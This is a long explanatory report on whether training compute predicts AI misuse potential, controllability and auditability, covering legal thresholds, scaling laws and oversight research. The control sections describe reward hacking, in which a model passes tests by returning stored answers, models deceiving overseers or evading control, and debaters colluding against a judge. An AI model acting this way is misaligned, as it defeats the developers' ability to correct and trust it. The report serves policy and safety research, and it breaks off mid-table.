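# Training compute and AI risk: the evidence on misuse, control and auditing

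## Training compute and the three claims made about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers know the number roughly before they start, because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to identify the models that deserve special attention. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both written for developers of the most advanced models, set theirs at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). These thresholds rest on three claims about models trained with more compute: that they can do more harm if misused, that they are harder to control, and that they are harder for outsiders to check. People often treat the three as a single claim, though any one of them could be true while the others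 are false.

### What the number counts

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The training software measures the error in each prediction and changes each parameter slightly to reduce it. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, repeats this process over trillions of tokens. It produces a model that continues text well but is not yet a good assistant.

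Post-training follows pre-training and today consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training compute includes both stages, so a single total doesn't show how much went to building ability and how much to shaping conduct. The total also excludes inference compute, which the finished model uses each time it answers, even though a model will often answer a question better if it works on it longer.

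Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP counts operations and is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the first US measure with a compute threshold, used 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

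For most language models a short formula gives the total. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and so

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers who must work out which side of a line they are on. It suits "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter, so long as the model does not take in so much text at once that comparing tokens with one another adds appreciably to the bill.

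Training a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13). That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

The Commission also accepts a calculation from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. In one example, it assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that speed, 16,000 chips would need about eight weeks to train the 405-billion-parameter model.

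Which compute to count is partly a matter of convention. The EU's lawmakers wanted to include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model (*Recital 111*). Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge. The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from the larger one.

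Outsiders have to estimate training compute, and their estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the main public database, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces its error bands. These are a factor of three either way for figures Epoch AI is confident of, ten for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, and each band is meant to contain the true figure nine times in ten. Even with a confident estimate of 3.8 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore be above 10^26. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. But Our World in Data found that about half of the models Epoch AI counts as notable have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

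### Misuse, control and auditing

The misuse claim is that the more compute a model is trained with, the more it adds to the harm a malicious person could do without it. A model that recites a public textbook on explosives adds little, however alarming its output, because that person could already read the textbook.

The control claim is that controllability falls as training compute rises. Controllability is how reliably developers and users can make a model do what they intend, and correct or stop it when it does not. Harm can occur even when the people in charge mean well, because they may still fail to get what they asked for. Reducing misuse can conflict with keeping a model controllable, since a model that refuses criminal requests is less controllable for those users, while a perfectly obedient model would help them.

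Auditability is how well people, including people outside the company, can find out what a model can do, what it tends to do and why. The auditing claim is that this gets harder as training compute increases. An audit can fail because the model is hard to understand or behaves differently when tested, or because the developer refuses access. Only the first two problems could be direct effects of compute, since secrecy is a business decision. If the companies with the largest models are also the most secretive, large models would appear harder to check in a survey of audits even if their inner workings were no more obscure than those of small ones. A failed audit also undermines the evidence on misuse and control, because an auditor who cannot establish what a model does cannot say how much it helps a criminal or how well it obeys.

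### The claims in official words

Executive Order 14110 addressed both misuse and control. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model", which meant a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful across a wide range of contexts. Such a model also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

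The Biden administration gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two concern misuse. The third concerns control, but also auditing, since a model that can deceive its overseers can presumably deceive an examiner. The definition covered any model that could do these things, even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from asking for them.

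The definition gives a rough number of parameters but no number of operations. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in a later section of the order, which covers the companies that must report to the government. It was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the figure was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This difference suggests that the drafters did not think the number of operations was enough to measure danger.

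The European texts explain the reasoning more explicitly. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 110* states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". They also depend on factors such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. The listed risks include intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 does not use the word compute, but Recital 111 describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The lawmakers based this judgement on the state of the art when the Act took effect.

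The European Commission's text of *Article 51* then turns the approximation into a legal presumption. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a ground for exemption. The European argument therefore depends on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

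The auditing claim has by far the least official support. The American order mentions "AI's opacity and complexity" as something that safety policy must navigate. European lawmakers conceded in Recital 111 that people might understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it was on the market. Both remarks bear on auditing, but they concern advanced AI in general. Neither text contains the claim that a model becomes more opaque as its training compute rises, so support for that claim has to come from elsewhere.

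### Cause, predictor or filter

The claim that more compute means more risk can be read in three ways, and much of the disagreement over compute arises because people answer one reading with evidence about another.

On the causal reading, using more compute to train a model, with the same method and kind of data, makes the model more useful to criminals, harder to control, or harder to audit. The usual reason to expect this is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute.

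On the predictive reading, you can make a fair guess at a model's risk from its training compute alone, across existing models from many developers using many methods. This could be true even if compute did not cause risk. Developers who can afford enormous training runs can also afford better data and engineers, and they reach more users, so compute and risk might rise together only because both rise with a developer's funding. Compute could also contribute to risk without predicting it well. If methods improve fast enough, a new model trained with modest compute will outdo an old one trained with ten times as much, even though more compute would have made either model stronger.

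On the screening reading, compute need only be good enough for deciding whom to examine. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Several of the merits they list are unrelated to danger; they note that compute is quantifiable and that people can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. A threshold can be a useful filter even if it predicts danger poorly. Suppose that ten models in a hundred are dangerous, and that forty exceed a compute threshold, including all ten. Three out of four models above the threshold are then harmless, so it is a poor way to judge any one of them, but it still spares sixty developers an examination without missing a dangerous model. If the threshold were raised until it missed one dangerous model, its value as a filter would depend on what that model could do and what examining the others would have cost,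 which are questions of policy as much as of computer science. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, has already called the EU's threshold outdated, with tens of models about to cross it.

Anthropic's position shows that one can doubt the predictive claim about compute and still want to use compute as a filter. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. That total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the very largest Claude models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". McCandlish concluded that compute tracks capability advances less accurately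 than outsiders suppose, and that a threshold at 10^26 alone may miss strong models. Yet Anthropic's remedy includes another compute threshold, at 10^25, alongside attention to what models can do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

Any one of the three claims can hold without the others, so the kind of evidence matters. Reasoning from how training works can show why to expect an effect, but not how large it is. Experiments on a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in nearly the same way, come closest to testing causation because little but scale varies, though the results may not carry over to other developers' models. Statistics across many models bear on prediction, but half the compute figures are missing. Trials with people measure uplift, the gain in performance that a model's help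 brings, so they bear on misuse more directly than any test of the model alone, but a trial with one or two models can hardly reveal a trend in compute. Incidents and outside audits concern real systems in real use, but coverage is uneven because someone has to notice an incident and a developer usually has to agree to an audit. The record of laws bears on screening because it shows which models a compute threshold caught, which it missed, and what the authorities did next. Strong evidence of one kind does not make up for the absence of another. For example, an experiment could establish beyond doubt that scale makes models in one family more dangerous without helping a regulator decide where to set a threshold for the whole industry.

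## The theoretical case that more compute means more potential for misuse

The argument that more training compute creates more potential for misuse has four steps: more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error brings broader skill, some of that skill is dangerous, and people who intend harm can get access to it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds with much the same argument, but they concede that every correlation in it is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Each step needs its own test, because the correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than the correlation at any one step. Suppose that the correlations between compute and error (ignoring the sign), error and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8, that the relationships are linear, and that each quantity affects only the next.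 The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

### From compute to prediction error

The first link has the firmest support. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a large body of text, the training software takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, then averages the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

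Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is a floor that no model can go below, because writers have a choice of next word, so even an ideal predictor would often guess wrong. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. These penalties shrink as P and D grow, respectively.

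The constants first published with the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

Since training compute is about 6 × P × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more text. The best split increases both at nearly the same rate. Putting that split into the corrected formula gives these figures:

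| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.143 | |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

The step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much compute as the step before it and lowers the loss by a third less. At 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the model gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 14.1, 14.8 and 15.3 per cent. Even a perfect predictor would give it no more than about 16.2 per cent.

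These figures are extrapolations. Even a run combining the largest model in the original experiments (16 billion parameters) with the most data (500 billion tokens) would take only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2,000 times less than 10^26. The floor is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, which is about as large as the whole drop in loss from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The advice on splitting a compute budget is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it under various changes to the method.

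Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and did better across a large range of tasks. The result supports the formula, but it also shows that two models with the same training compute can differ clearly in ability.

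The formula covers only pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The first link is therefore of little use for assessing a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning.

### From prediction error to skill

A fall in loss from 1.912 to 1.880 is small but can matter for misuse, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) explains why. Most of the loss is the floor, which is unrelated to the model's competence. The model's misunderstandings contribute only to the part above the floor, and by the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of that part.

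Their example is a sentence in which city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the councillors. A model that gives the two groups equal probability when asked who feared violence incurs an avoidable loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose that one token in every thousand depends on solving a puzzle of this sort. Learning to solve them all would lower a model's average loss by only 0.0007, even though the skill matters in almost any document. On that assumption, the drop in loss of 0.032 between 10^25 and 10^26 could come from learning about 46 skills that each lower the loss by the same amount.

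Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on comprehension questions track its loss above the floor, and derive from this that its competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills. Ten thousand skills make about 4 × 10^14 different sets of four, more than any training text could illustrate, so a model that is good at even a tenth of these sets must be good at many that its training text never illustrated. If this is right, a developer cannot establish that a model is harmless by checking that no training document contained a complete harmful procedure.

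Small gains also compound over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task at the first mistake. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. This matters for misuse because serious attacks usually have many stages.

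The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models become less accurate as a task goes on. They asked models to keep a running sum and supplied all the necessary numbers. Larger models kept the sum correct for many more turns, even when smaller models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy fell partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. Increasing model size did not fix this, but letting the model reason before answering did, which takes inference compute.

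Experiments conflict on whether models with lower loss are more skilled. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On four of the twelve sets, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores were no better than random guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then rose, an example of the sudden abilities that complicate control.

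Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or jumped. They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. A loss of 2.2 in one laboratory therefore can't be compared with 1.9 in another.

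Holding the training text fixed removes part of the conflict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such work, reports that loss then corresponds to capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, while attempts to predict particular tasks directly from compute have had mixed results. However, Lourie and colleagues found tasks that scale irregularly even with fixed data, so the second link is reliable for broad ability but weak for any one skill. This is a problem for the misuse claim, which depends on a few particular skills. But one of the irregular patterns is a sudden jump, so the finding is not altogether reassuring either.

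### From skill to danger

A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and in many technical fields the two draw on the same knowledge. A programmer who can find a flaw in software can repair it or exploit it. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The contest was meant to improve defence, but the same skill would help an attacker. In chemistry, the report describes how researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, got it to make them more toxic.

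A developer who trains a model to be better at everything will therefore make it better at some harmful things too, without intending to. But this depends on the data as well as on compute. Developers can leave pathogen data out of training, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities. Two models trained with equal compute could then differ greatly in their harmful abilities. The results on combined skills are a reason to doubt that filtering removes all such abilities, though they don't show that it fails.

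A model can also be dangerous without much compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. They warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. AlphaFold's training compute was about a thousandth of the 10^23 threshold that Executive Order 14110 set specifically for models trained on biological sequences.

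These exceptions undermine one use of the chain. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for overseeing the most advanced models, suggested that once tests have shown a model to lack dangerous capabilities, regulators could exempt every model they expect to perform worse. This is sound only if models that perform worse in general are also worse at every dangerous skill. A small specialist model, or a general model with unusual training data, can perform worse overall but be better at a dangerous skill.

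The third link also assumes that lack of knowledge is what stops people from causing harm, but often something else does. The *International AI Safety Report* cites experts who argue that a novice seeking a biological or chemical weapon would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack requires working instructions, materials and practical skill, and that a novice has an independent one-in-ten chance of securing each. The chance of success is then one in a thousand. A model that supplies perfect instructions raises it tenfold, to one in a hundred, so if a hundred people try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 1. After that, no improvement in the instructions can raise the chance further, however much compute is used to train the next model.

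The ceiling of one in a hundred could rise if a model can help in other ways. The report describes models that can troubleshoot over video and provide some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually acquire in the laboratory. If such coaching raised the novice's chance of having the necessary practical skill from one in ten to one in two, the overall chance would be one in twenty. Materials are harder for a model to supply. Money is also a barrier, but a smaller one in computer crime, where a successful attack can fund the next.

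Software attacks have fewer physical bottlenecks than chemical or biological ones because the weapon is code and the target is on a network. More skill should therefore lead to harm more directly, and a single curve relating compute to misuse would hide this difference. The effect also depends on whom the model helps. An expert who already has a laboratory or a hacking team mainly lacks time, which a model can save. Only trials that measure uplift can settle whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices, which the *International AI Safety Report* treats as an open question.

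### From danger to harm

A dangerous ability does no harm until someone who wants to misuse it has access to it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and users send requests to its servers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Researchers have got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But if the developer discovers such a failure or another hazard after release, it can patch the model or withdraw it.

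None of this is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy without the developer seeing how it is used, and can retrain it to comply with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist. Release is also irreversible. Two models with the same training compute and ability can therefore have very different misuse potential, depending on whether the developer releases the weights after training.

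An open-weight model's size limits, to some extent, who can misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, observes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, and argues that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. At the frontier, the scale that makes an open model more capable therefore also puts it out of a lone amateur's reach, at least until someone distils it into a smaller model or a third party hosts an altered copy.

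Closed access delays wider access to the most advanced AI capabilities, but only by months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag of six to seven months for skills in cyberattack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

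### How dangerous abilities spread

Dangerous abilities would spread even if no developer ever released its parameters, because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

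performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields a better model each year.

This has two effects. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

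Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to reach at the start, and improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost tenfold in each period. A large company that spends $100 million on training reaches it after one period, a smaller firm that spends $10 million after two, and a research group that spends $1 million after three. By then the large company's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, and that model may have other, more dangerous abilities. Dangerous abilities therefore appear first in the largest training runs and then spread to developers who are harder to watch. Heim and Pilz's summary of the argument, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls the interval between first appearance and spread the "critical period", during which governments and companies can prepare.

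Cheaper chips let more developers cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they don't change how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, which brings it below the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore more useful for detecting an ability when it first appears than for tracking its spread.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that investments stay constant, that everyone shares the same improvements and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax each assumption in turn. Leaders widen their lead when they invest more or keep their algorithms secret. Performance ceilings narrow the lead, since a developer who has nearly solved a problem gains little from further efficiency while others catch up. People who use released or stolen parameters don't have to pay for training.

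A company with better, secret algorithms may also reach an ability before a rival that uses more compute, contrary to the prediction that the largest training runs get there first. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier-advancing models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this can happen in practice. The prediction is more reliable for a single developer, which uses the same methods across its models at any one time, than for the industry.

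### The same abilities in defenders' hands

The main reply to the misuse argument is that defenders gain from the same abilities. If a model can find flaws in software, the people responsible for that software can use the model first and fix what it finds. On this view, more compute strengthens both attack and defence, and the risk depends on the balance between them. Pilz and colleagues' own model gives this reply some support, because in it the companies with the best AI models can build defensive tools before weaker attackers catch up.

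This works only if defenders have the ability early and can act on it within the critical period. Software often meets both conditions, since a developer can fix a flaw and send the patch to everyone, but not where operators are slow to install patches. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers do not. Safeguards that make a model refuse every question about software flaws also hamper defenders, while attackers can turn to an open-weight model instead. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights help defenders too, because a hospital or utility can adapt such a model and run it on its own machines without depending on a supplier.

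Having more capable models helps defenders less where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suspect that this is true of parts of biotechnology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. A performance ceiling makes this worse because defenders lose their lead, leaving only the underlying balance between attack and defence, though large companies could still run more copies of their models.

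Much of the defence against biological misuse has to come from outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report* lists screening of orders for synthetic DNA, surveillance for outbreaks, broad-spectrum antivirals and measures to reduce the spread of pathogens indoors. Screening controls access to materials, which a better model does not supply, so it could keep the overall risk down even as models give better instructions. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which is hardly enough time for governments to build such defences, so they would have to start before the dangerous ability appears.

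## The theoretical case that larger models are harder to control and audit

A developer can refuse criminal requests, or warn defenders about a new ability, only if it knows what its model can do and can make the model behave as intended. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three problems that make this difficult. The unexpected-capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and can emerge even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. The deployment-safety problem is that developers cannot precisely specify what they want from a model, reliably make it comply, or stop determined users from bypassing its safeguards. The proliferation problem is that a model can spread through release, theft or imitation before anyone finds the danger. When Meta offered researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model on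 restricted terms in February 2023, users posted them publicly within about a week.

These problems aggravate one another. Nobody can design a safeguard against an unknown ability or recall a model that has already spread. *Frontier AI Regulation* links the three problems to compute only through capability, on the grounds that models trained with more FLOP tend to have broader and deeper abilities. Whether larger models are harder to control or audit depends on more specific mechanisms, which are different for control and for auditing.

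### Control: a stronger optimiser and a flawed goal

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the developer meant to encourage it. A developer who wants good software cannot measure quality directly, so they reward something measurable, such as passing a set of tests. The score usually matches what the developer wants, but a program can also pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Researchers call this mismatch goal misspecification.

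The damage from optimising against a flawed score depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose a score equals an answer's real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If training picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the winner scores about 2.2 standard deviations of quality above average, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is error. Picking the best of 1,000 raises the score to about 4.6, again half quality and half error, so the answer is better even though the score overstates its quality by twice as much. When a score's only flaw is random error, optimising harder therefore makes the score less trustworthy without making the model worse.

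A loophole is more serious because it is rare and scores very highly. Suppose one in every 10,000 strategies a model might try exploits a loophole and scores higher than any honest strategy. A model that tries 100 strategies during training has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A model that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and reinforcement then trains the model to use it regularly, so in this case more optimisation makes behaviour worse.

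Each attempt during reinforcement learning uses compute, so more compute lets a model try more strategies, including ones that exploit flaws in the score. A more capable model also proposes cleverer strategies and needs fewer attempts. Pre-training involves no such search, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in how strongly they were optimized against a flawed score. Developers can limit the problem by closing the loopholes they notice. Only experiments with deliberately flawed rewards can show how often exploits outscore the intended strategies in practice.

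### Control: a supervisor less skilled than the model

Where no automatic test exists, a person or a trusted model has to judge the output. If this supervisor misses an error, the wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not correct it. If the wrong answer is more persuasive than the correct one, training favours it.

The number of errors that get through is the number the model makes multiplied by the share its supervisor misses. If a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its supervisor misses a tenth of them, one gets through. If a better model makes only four errors but its supervisor misses half, two get through. Greater skill therefore worsens control only if the share of missed errors grows proportionally more than the number of errors falls, and this need not happen.

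Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap in skill. One of their tests was a debate. Two debaters defended opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge without access to the source material picked a winner. Engels and colleagues gave judges and debaters Elo ratings, as in chess, so that the probability of the judge succeeding is

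p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)),

where G is the judge's rating at this game and H the debaters' rating. Equal ratings give an even chance, and a judge who is 400 points behind succeeds one time in eleven.

A rating at one game differs from general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They fit a line with three parts. Below a general ability of g₁, a model cannot play and its game rating is flat. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows and the rating is flat again. In between,

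game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is general ability, E₁ the lowest game rating and α the slope. If judge and debaters were both on the same sloping line, a judge 400 points behind in general ability would succeed 9 per cent of the time with a slope of 1 and 24 per cent with a slope of one half. With a slope of zero, the gap would make no difference.

On three of the four question sets, judges' ratings in the debates rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. A more capable debater was therefore no harder to judge, which counts against the idea that a skill gap by itself defeats supervision. Engels and colleagues had expected this because a persuasive liar in a debate faces an opponent who can expose the lie. That protection would disappear if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, which the experiment did not test.

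Their estimate for larger gaps is less encouraging. They model a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every step must succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who guessed. The estimate is fragile because the models they tested span only 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation, and because each set had just 20 questions. If each pairing of judge and debaters was tested once on each question, the standard error for one pairing would be about 11 percentage points, though fitting many pairings together reduces it.

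This mechanism depends on the gap in capability between the model and its supervisor. A developer who improves the supervising model as fast as the supervised one can keep that gap constant, however much compute both require. People do not improve that fast, so the gap is more likely to widen when they supervise without help from a model.

### Auditing: predictable error, unpredictable skills

An auditor has to find out what a model does but, unlike a supervisor, doesn't have to correct it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a model's overall error but not its particular skills. They compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one skill can change abruptly while the overall error falls smoothly, because it accounts for so little of that error.

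Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent right. Such jumps make it hard to forecast abilities before training, and they stop auditors from using a small model as a stand-in for a large one. But an auditor who has the finished model can test its addition directly.

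A skill is harder to audit when nobody thinks to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task nobody had designed the models to do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent achieved by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. An auditor who did not think to ask about reoffending would have missed both the ability and the bias.

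Ganguli and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be harder to characterise. They give examples but don't measure the difficulty, and one of their results suggests the opposite. The toxicity of models' text rose smoothly with size, so a developer could have forecast it. The difficulty depends on capability, because an auditor has more to overlook in a model with more skills, so compute matters only to the extent that it produces those skills.

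### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists the training compute at which each of many abilities first appeared. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times as much compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and no major change of architecture. That is the highest figure in the list and a quarter of the EU threshold. Wei and colleagues warn that better data could produce an ability with less compute.

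In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers keep score. As with long tasks, small gains per step compound: if an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, and each is right with probability p, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
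|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
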